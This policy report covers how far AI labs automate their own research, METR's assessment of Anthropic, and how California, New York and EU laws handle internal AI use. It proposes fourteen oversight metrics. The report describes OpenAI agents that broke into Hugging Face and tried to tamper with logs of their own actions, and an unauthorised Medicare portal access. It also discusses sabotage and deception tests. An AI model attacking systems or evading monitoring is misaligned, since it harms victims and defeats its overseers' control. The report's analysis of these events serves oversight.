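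The count leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which may include much of the work that is hardest to judge, such as deciding whether an odd result is a discovery or an error. Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. They can rise because agents improve or because people learn which tasks to keep for themselves, and they can stall even as agents improve if people give them harder work.

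Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), a less favourable view than the company's own. Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about the trend but note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

An intervention rate shows how far agents still depend on people, but a fall in the rate would be ambiguous. *Comprehension Audits* notes that the rate does not distinguish between a researcher who understands and corrects the code and one who simply asks for another attempt when the program fails. The rate would also fall if people stopped checking the agents' work.

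OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than these numbers, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. It still believes that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but the report does not estimate by how much.

According to the same report, OpenAI confined its model Astra to more secure research environments on 7 August after seeing early evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while use for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, making up about 85 per cent of the loss. Astra-class models had therefore used about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2 per cent. Researchers had moved most of the freed compute to other models, so a government that restricted only a company's most capable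 model might slow the company's research less than expected.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

All of OpenAI's figures come from agents that researchers were guiding. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents on whole research questions. They took the questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, so the agents could not look up the answers.

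Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Writing and running the code was therefore no longer the bottleneck. This fits OpenAI's account of its own work, in which agents take on more and more tasks while people judge the ideas and results.

Two case studies cannot establish how often agents fail at open-ended research. Authors may also judge an answer more strictly when it differs from their own. Besides the two rejections, there have been successes. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops are usually easier to enter than the main conference. In another case, AI systems working on their own produced better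 solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had.

The experiment is even weaker evidence of how much AI speeds up a company that keeps people in charge, because an agent that cannot produce an acceptable paper alone can still save an expert weeks of programming.

### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), that version gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible.

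Anthropic later published other estimates in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 in September was a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). The estimate in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7 times.

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of a small sample of staff, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic's report also overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially long before full automation. On 19 May, METR published a broader Frontier Risk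 Report covering February and March.

METR then had much closer access from 12 August to 29 October. Using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, it held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* appeared on 5 November. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

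Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By this estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 on the Haiku card because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. Public data alone would have made progress look slower, which supports the argument that early signs of an intelligence explosion could be visible only inside companies.

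Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower number: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests.

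METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The tests favour work whose results are easy to check, so they may overstate the improvement in research as a whole. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports another of METR's caveats, that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

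### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. The 80 per cent figure is a judgement because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without its own models.

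On a simple reading, the estimate also explains how the pace could double even if additional help from AI sped it up by less than a factor of two. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without that help would be 1.2. Progress is then about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration, the same calculation gives roughly 1.2 to 2.1.

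Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled its pace is therefore compatible with METR's main finding, because the two use different baselines. Anthropic compared its current pace with what that pace would be without AI, while METR compared it with Anthropic's actual pace in the past. METR still thought Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

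Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, about twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain does not speed up the company's progress by the same amount. If both estimates were right, a twelvefold gain for individuals would have less than doubled the speed of the company's progress.

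METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the finding. Their interviews also suggested that research still advanced mainly through AI assistance, with few fully autonomous contributions, though the staff saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

A doubling is far from the tenfold acceleration in the growth calculation, and it does not show that the feedback loop sustains itself. Anthropic was also adding other resources during the period, and the pace could stop rising once AI systems have taken over the easiest tasks to automate. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

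### What outsiders can check

The main figures measure different things, and an outsider who treats them all as measures of speed will overestimate what they show.

| Figure | What it measures | Who produced or checked it | What an outsider cannot infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude "leads" 26% of research work (August 2026) | How much of a task AI completes from a high-level request | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | Whether research is faster, or whether people understand the results |
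| Claude writes over 80% of merged code (May 2026) | Who wrote the code | Anthropic | The value of the code, or who chose the experiments |
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (August 2026) | How long agents run | OpenAI | How much useful work they do |
| Over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks need intervention (2026) | How often people step in | OpenAI, with an AI classifier | Why they stepped in, or how much time the agent saved |
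| Authors rejected both agent-run research projects (July 2026) | Quality of open-ended research | The papers' original authors | How often agents would fail on other questions |
| Test scores growing 1.9 times as fast (October 2026) | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | METR, using Anthropic's data | How much of the rise AI caused, or whether it will last |

METR's figure is the most useful for detecting an acceleration because it measures results instead of activity. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions targeted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

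METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they affected important findings. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot repeat the analysis or test METR's 80 per cent estimate. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

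ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check. But he argued that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would help competitors go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a strong reason to keep technical details from the public, though a government agency could receive them in confidence.

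The secrecy also benefits Anthropic commercially, as McCandlish acknowledged, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A company in that position has reasons to tell investors that its progress is fast and regulators that it is manageable. An outside estimate helps with both the secrecy and these incentives, but METR could make its assessment only because Anthropic invited it, and the assessment did not cover OpenAI or any other developer.

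The size of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's safety rules, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish promised a separate report on the company's status under the policy, so Anthropic would make the first public ruling on whether it had crossed its own threshold.

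## What current laws require companies to disclose about internal use

METR could study Anthropic's research from the inside only because Anthropic invited it. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require AI companies to tell a public authority about some of the risks of their most capable models, in some cases including models that only their own staff use. These laws focus on accidents and catastrophic harm, and none requires a company to disclose how much of its research is done by AI systems.

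### California: confidential summaries of internal risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any company that has started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, even if the company never releases the model. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

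California requires a company to publish a transparency report, including a summary of its risk assessments, when it deploys a new model. The law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so this report is not due while the company uses the model only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

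Other duties do cover internal use. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses.

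Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly here as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A sudden acceleration of AI research would not meet this definition unless it created such a risk.

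The duty to report accidents is also narrow. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" require either harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, or a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The only kind that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. This deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it.

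The company has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, and the report must state whether the incident involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

State law exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, and only officials who need to know may read the summaries. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. That provision does not mention the internal-use summaries, so it does not explicitly permit officials to alert the federal government if they read in one that a company's models were evading oversight.

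From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymised and combined information, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

Employees are another source of information. The law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. A researcher whose only concern was that AI systems had taken over most of the research might not be protected, because fast automation isn't in itself a specific danger.

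The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties.

### New York: a register of developers and a shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought it close to the California law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require the same safety frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way.

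Large developers will also have to send New York confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe these provisions as nearly identical to California's, but note that New York's law covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. They also find no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections.

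New York also requires large developers to register. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must tell the Department of Financial Services who it is and who owns it, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. It must renew this statement every two years. California's officials have to work out for themselves which companies their law covers. Anthropic and OpenAI are easy to identify, but it is harder to identify a laboratory that sells no AI models and belongs to a larger group that earns its money from something else.

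New York requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but the deadlines run from different points. California counts from when the company discovers the incident. New York counts from when the company has "made or reached the determination" that an incident has occurred, according to Hochul's signing memo, which is reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If a company took three weeks to decide whether an event met the definition, New York's deadline could fall later than California's.

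A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system and can write detailed rules. It may be able to settle some ambiguities the two laws share. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Europe: wider duties and a voluntary code

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A code of practice sets out how. The code is voluntary, as RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* explains, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

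Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model with systemic risk that they place on the market. Pistillo highlights two parts of this report. The company must describe how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also describe in general terms how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. These reporting requirements are the closest that any of these rules come to requiring disclosure about research automation, but a company can meet them without giving any figures.

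The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the power covers only new models until August 2027, when it extends to those already on the market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

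| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Same thresholds, with a link to New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What they report about internal use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months | Similar summaries | A safety framework; a detailed report if the model counts as "placed on the market" |
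| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours from determination; 24 hours if life is at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | Safety framework and reports on deployed models | Safety framework and reports on deployed models | Summaries in some cases |
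| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

### Whether the EU Act reaches internal use at all

Unlike the two state laws, the EU Act does not explicitly mention models that a company uses only internally. To decide whether it covers them, lawyers have to interpret terms that come from the regulation of ordinary products. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this an open question and sets out the arguments on both sides.

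The argument that the Act covers internal use starts with AI systems, meaning models combined with the software and tools that let them act. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use". It also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output for use there. An American company that gave its Paris staff an internal coding agent could come under the Act in more than one of these ways.

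The argument against coverage is that the Act treats general-purpose models differently from systems. Its duties for these models begin when a company places them "on the market", and using a model internally does not seem to count. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, adds an exception for a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential for providing a product or service to others.

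Pistillo's main reply also comes from Recital 97, which says that a model counts as placed on the market if a company builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model can hardly do research without access to code, computing power and other tools, so one doing research inside a company will nearly always be part of a system. Otherwise, Pistillo argues, the Act would cover a company's internal use of weaker, specialised AI but exempt its most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines also give him some support, since the law firm Freshfields notes that their examples of placing a model on the market include some use for internal processes.

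But this reply does not remove the exception for internal processes. Although Anthropic's use of Claude to write code for the next Claude looks essential to a product, very little exploratory research does, since most of it never leads to anything a company sells.

A separate exemption covers AI that a company developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads it narrowly, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research. He explains the difference using the EU's chemicals law. That law treats scientific research as work in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and product research as work that can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific research, while using thousands of agents to improve a commercial model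 would not.

EU data protection law suggests a broader reading, because it directs courts to interpret scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. Even on that reading, a model that a company also sells to customers would not have research as its sole purpose. A model built only to automate research, and never sold, would have a better claim to the exemption. The most important models in a software-driven intelligence explosion might be of this kind.

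A company that kept its automated research, and everything the research produced, outside the Union might also avoid the Act until it sold a resulting model there. Pistillo says it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union".

Kwon and Casper also conclude that the Act probably covers most internal use of general-purpose models, but they rely on Pistillo's analysis, so their agreement adds little evidence. Pistillo wrote his paper for a legal commentary on the Act. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, co-wrote the September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions with 21 others. Winter says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most consequential provisions allow "more than one reasonable interpretation".

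### How an internal model can escape clear rules

Rules that clearly cover internal use can still miss much of it. Both state laws require developers to explain in their frameworks how they review risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively." Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long or how much the company uses the model, how deeply it has built the model into its work, or how far it relies on the results. A model might begin as an experiment for ten researchers and end up running most of the company's training jobs without anyone making a decision that triggered a review.

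Internal models also change more often than products. Customers want a stable version, so a company normally releases models at intervals and can assess each one. Inside the company, engineers can retrain a model on their own code, give it new permissions or connect it to other agents every day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and changes daily in February. By March it may be much more capable, but the company has no duty to update the assessment if it judged each change too small to matter. The European code requires a company to review a model again when it gains new tools or substantially more computing power, but the company still decides whether a change is material.

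The assessment may also cover a different model from the one customers use. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, trained to comply with any request. Staff may let these versions edit code or start training runs, which a public chatbot cannot do. A public report on the released model would then contain little information about the risk inside the company.

Both states receive summaries from companies instead of test data or logs, and neither law creates a way to verify them. California prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but to prove a statement false, the state would need other evidence of what happened inside the company.

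The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill in the US Senate, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. Its main sanction for not complying, however, is a ban on deploying the model outside the company. Officials would also have to know that an internal model existed before they could ask for it. New York's register helps officials find developers but does not list the models each one uses.

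Kwon and Casper are inconsistent about what European law requires. They argue that building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market. Later they say that regulators would mostly receive only the general safety framework for internal systems, because the detailed reports are due when a company places a model on the market. If the first claim is right, the detailed reports should also be due for many internal models, which would narrow the disclosure gap.

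Several proposals aim to close the gaps in current law. One would apply the law whenever a system does work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards, whatever the company calls it. This would target the risk well but depend on the company's description of its own work. Another would start the duties once a model had used a fixed amount of computing power internally. That would be easier to check, but it would catch some harmless uses and miss some dangerous ones. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays suggests that companies already have much of the data for such a rule.

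### Testing the laws on the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how these definitions and deadlines work in practice. It happened during internal tests, so a law about released products would not cover it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026) give the main dates.

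| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents probably carried it out, and moves to contain them |
| By the end of July | OpenAI announces that it is working with Hugging Face on the incident |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, publish detailed reports |

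OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face had made it public. Only better monitoring inside OpenAI could have shortened that delay, because the reporting deadlines all start when the company discovers or recognises an incident.

It is doubtful that the break-in was a critical safety incident under California law. It does not appear to have killed or injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage, so only the provision on deception could apply. Chan and colleagues write that the agents tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. OpenAI could answer that this happened during a test, but the exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and these were tests of hacking skill. It is harder to determine whether the behaviour showed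 a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The company makes that judgement first and has an interest in concluding that it did not.

Suppose that the break-in did qualify everywhere, and that each deadline ran from 20 July:

| Rule | Latest date for a report | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 23 July | Not yet in effect |
| EU code, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | Applicable to signatories, but the Commission could not yet impose fines |
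| California, 15 days | 4 August | In effect |

California's deadline fell after OpenAI's public announcement, so it could not have forced earlier disclosure. New York's rule would have been faster if it had been in effect, but the 72 hours would have started only once OpenAI determined that the event met the definition.

The European code was the most likely to produce an earlier report to a government. Its definition of a serious incident is broader than the American one, and Kwon and Casper note that it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even by models a company never releases. Whether it applied here depends on which models the agents were running. If OpenAI already sold them in Europe, the duty to report was fairly clear. If they were unreleased, the company could point to the Act's exclusion for research and testing before a model reaches the market or goes into service.

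All of these reports would have gone to officials. Under California's rules, the public would have learned of the break-in no earlier than the annual report due on 1 January 2027, more than five months after OpenAI learned of its agents' role, and that report would not have named the company. The public found out much sooner because the victim and the developer disclosed the break-in voluntarily.

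A second OpenAI incident, in June 2026, involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The definition of an incident in California's SB 53 includes harm outside the state, but the harms it counts are deaths, injuries and property damage. Access to a health portal can expose private records without causing any of these. Unless the deception provision applied, OpenAI would have had no duty under SB 53 to report the access. New York's definition is similar and would have led to the same result.

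Even for a reportable incident, the ordinary rules would not have required anyone to warn Australia. In California, the developer reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass the report to the federal government but has no duty to inform a foreign one. The developer does not have to tell the victim under that law either. Privacy or computer crime laws may impose other duties, but a government relying on the American AI laws would learn of such an incident only if a company or an official chose to tell it.

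### Accidents and the extent of automation

Even a better incident law would not require companies to report how much of their AI research is automated. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose steeply, but that was not an incident, so Anthropic did not have to file an incident report on it. A company could automate all of its research without an accident and never file one. It might mention the change in California's internal-use summaries if it thought the change affected catastrophic risk, but it could summarize that risk accurately without giving any measure of automation.

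To judge from incident counts whether safety is improving, regulators also need to know how much a company's agents work. If reported incidents doubled in a year, the agents might have become harder to control. But if the agents had also worked three times as many hours, incidents per hour would have fallen by a third.

The two kinds of report also differ in timing, because an incident report helps officials limit the damage and prevent a repetition after something has gone wrong, while a report on automation is supposed to give warning beforehand. Even a summary every three months could be too slow for that. If progress were ten times as fast as today, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now.

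Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal AI research or do not specify which quantities to report. Besides standard figures, they want companies to report where AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions and how they decide to expand the systems' internal use. They would apply the strictest requirements to companies at the frontier of automated research or above some threshold of capability. Rules that define reportable incidents by deaths and property damage cannot provide this information about internal research, however short the reporting deadline.

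### The case for leaving the laws as they are

One reason for caution is trade secrets. Competitors would gain a great deal from knowing how a company trains and tests its models, and even a confidential report can leak through a security breach. Kwon and Casper accept these concerns as legitimate. Detailed figures on automation could reveal which research methods work, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report for the same reason.

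This objection is stronger against publication than against confidential reporting. California already limits who can read the internal-use summaries, and banking and nuclear regulators already handle commercial secrets. But a state emergency office that held every leading company's research figures would attract spies, and it might lack the security to protect the figures or the expertise to interpret them.

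Cost is another objection. Writing reports takes time from the staff who know most about safety, and badly written rules could make a company seek approval for harmless experiments. New York will also charge large developers for the cost of running its disclosure system. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue that already calculate automation figures for their own use would spend little to send them to a regulator. Costs would rise much more if regulators wanted data they could verify, because they or outside auditors would then have to inspect records and interview staff.

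Overlapping rules add expense and don't always produce new information. A developer may have to report one incident to California, New York and the European Union, under different definitions and deadlines, and Illinois's SB 315 addresses the same subject. New York has a partial remedy, since its new office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A single federal rule could spare companies much of the duplication.

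Legislators also have a reason to wait before requiring more reports. SB 53 has been in effect only since January 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. California's Department of Technology must review new evidence relevant to SB 53 every year from 2027, and legislators could learn from the first reviews which reports are useful. Waiting does little harm if automation proceeds slowly, but if it speeds up, legislators could miss the months when a new reporting system would be most valuable.

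The existing state duties may not last long. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before Hochul first signed the New York law. Cooley notes that in March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. Unlike an executive order, an act of Congress can override a state law. If Congress did so without creating a federal replacement, American companies would no longer have to report on internal risk to any state, and the main remaining duty would come from an EU law that may not cover internal use.

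## Fourteen indicators for tracking AI research automation

A law requiring companies to report on automated research would have to specify what to count. In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics for this purpose. Public test scores, the usual evidence, mainly cover software engineering and measure what AI systems can do under test conditions. The proposed metrics would also track how companies use these systems in their research, whether progress speeds up as a result, and how well people still check the work.

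### How automation changes the oversight gap

The oversight gap is the difference between the checking that AI research needs and the checking it gets. Whether automation widens this gap depends partly on a company's capacity for oversight, meaning the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools it could use. Chan, Padarath and colleagues treat this capacity separately because a company can have it without using it. Managers in a hurry to release a model, for example, may skip a review even when they have the staff to do it.

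Suppose a team's AI agents produce 100 code changes a day and its reviewers can check 100. A year later the agents produce 300, and AI review tools let the same reviewers check 200. The reviewers have become twice as productive, but a third of the changes now go unchecked. This would matter less if the agents had also become more reliable than people, because their work would need less checking.

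Even with better review tools, staff might be unable to follow the mathematics behind some automated research. A company that needs fewer researchers also has fewer people who could notice a mistake, and a handful of them might make all the decisions about dangerous capabilities. If the improvement from one model to the next grows, each decision to train a model also carries more risk. Automation frees researchers from routine coding, and they could spend that time on oversight or on making models more capable, which would increase the oversight needed.

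### The fourteen metrics

| Type | Metric | What the company would record | What it helps to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. Tests of AI research skills | Scores on tasks such as reproducing papers or choosing ideas | Automation, pace |
| Experimental | 2. Comparisons with people | Results of AI systems alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Automation, pace, oversight |
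| Experimental | 3. Tests of oversight systems | Share of deliberately planted sabotage that the company's monitoring catches | Oversight |
| Experimental | 4. Misalignment tests | How often models deceive, sabotage or cheat in test settings | Oversight |
| Experimental | 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score | Automation, pace |
| Survey | 6. Staff views | How researchers use AI and how much they think it helps | Automation, pace, oversight |
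| Survey | 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | What part AI played in major research decisions, and who checked it | Automation, oversight |
| Operational | 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on research, on directing AI and on reviewing its work | Automation, oversight |
| Operational | 9. Defects in AI-generated work | Share of outputs with defects, and when people found them | Oversight |
| Operational | 10. Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine real research work | Oversight |
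| Organisational | 11. Research staff | Number, seniority and spread of performance | Automation, pace, oversight |
| Organisational | 12. Distribution of compute | Shares for training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Automation |
| Organisational | 13. Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | Automation |
| Organisational | 14. AI permissions | Actions that AI systems may take, and the approval each one needs | Automation, oversight |

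Companies already keep records of staff, spending and permissions, so those metrics would be easy to report. Tracking defects would take the most work, because a company would have to label which outputs came from AI and follow them for months.

### Measuring the pace of progress

Compute efficiency is the most direct of these progress measures. A company calculates how much less compute it needs to reach a fixed test score than it did a year earlier. Repeating the calculation every quarter could show whether efficiency was doubling faster, as it would at the start of an intelligence explosion. The results would also help in applying thresholds that companies have already set. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for instance, refers to compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year.

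The measure can rise even when the best models do not improve. A company might keep reducing the computation needed to score 50 per cent on a test without any model getting past 75 per cent. The result also depends on the size of the models compared. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a study in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10^15 operations, but 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company could therefore improve its figure by choosing a favourable scale. It could also do so by training on material that resembles the test. An outside body could prevent much of this by setting the tests and scales in advance.

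Efficiency figures also don't show whether an improvement came from AI systems, human researchers or better data. But they reveal little secret information, so they are good candidates for publication. Leading companies may want to advertise them. Companies that are behind would be more reluctant, but might agree to contribute to an industry average.

### Decisions, defects and subversion

To measure AI use in high-stakes decisions, a company could add a short questionnaire to the approval form for each major decision, such as launching a training run, dividing compute among teams or releasing a model. Staff would note whether an AI system proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how important the AI's role was and describe any checks on its work. The company could then report, for example, the share of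 decisions in which people mostly followed an AI recommendation.

This indicator measures who directs the research more directly than the share of code that AI writes, which some companies already publish. But researchers may play down the AI's part to protect their reputations. The company also decides what counts as high-stakes, so it could split one large training run into several approvals, each too small to report. The answers would reveal a company's strategy, which is a good reason to show them only to a government agency or an auditor.

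Defects found after review directly measure the oversight gap. The company would take a random sample of AI-generated work, including code, data analyses and records of how AI systems monitored training runs. For each item, it would record how people reviewed it, how serious any defects were, and whether they were found during review, afterwards, or only once the work was in use.

A low number of defects is reassuring only if the company keeps looking for them, because cutting back on testing would also lower the number. Companies may also count anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit as a review, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis. An auditor would need to see samples of the work to settle such questions. The public could see the overall trend without learning about particular weaknesses.

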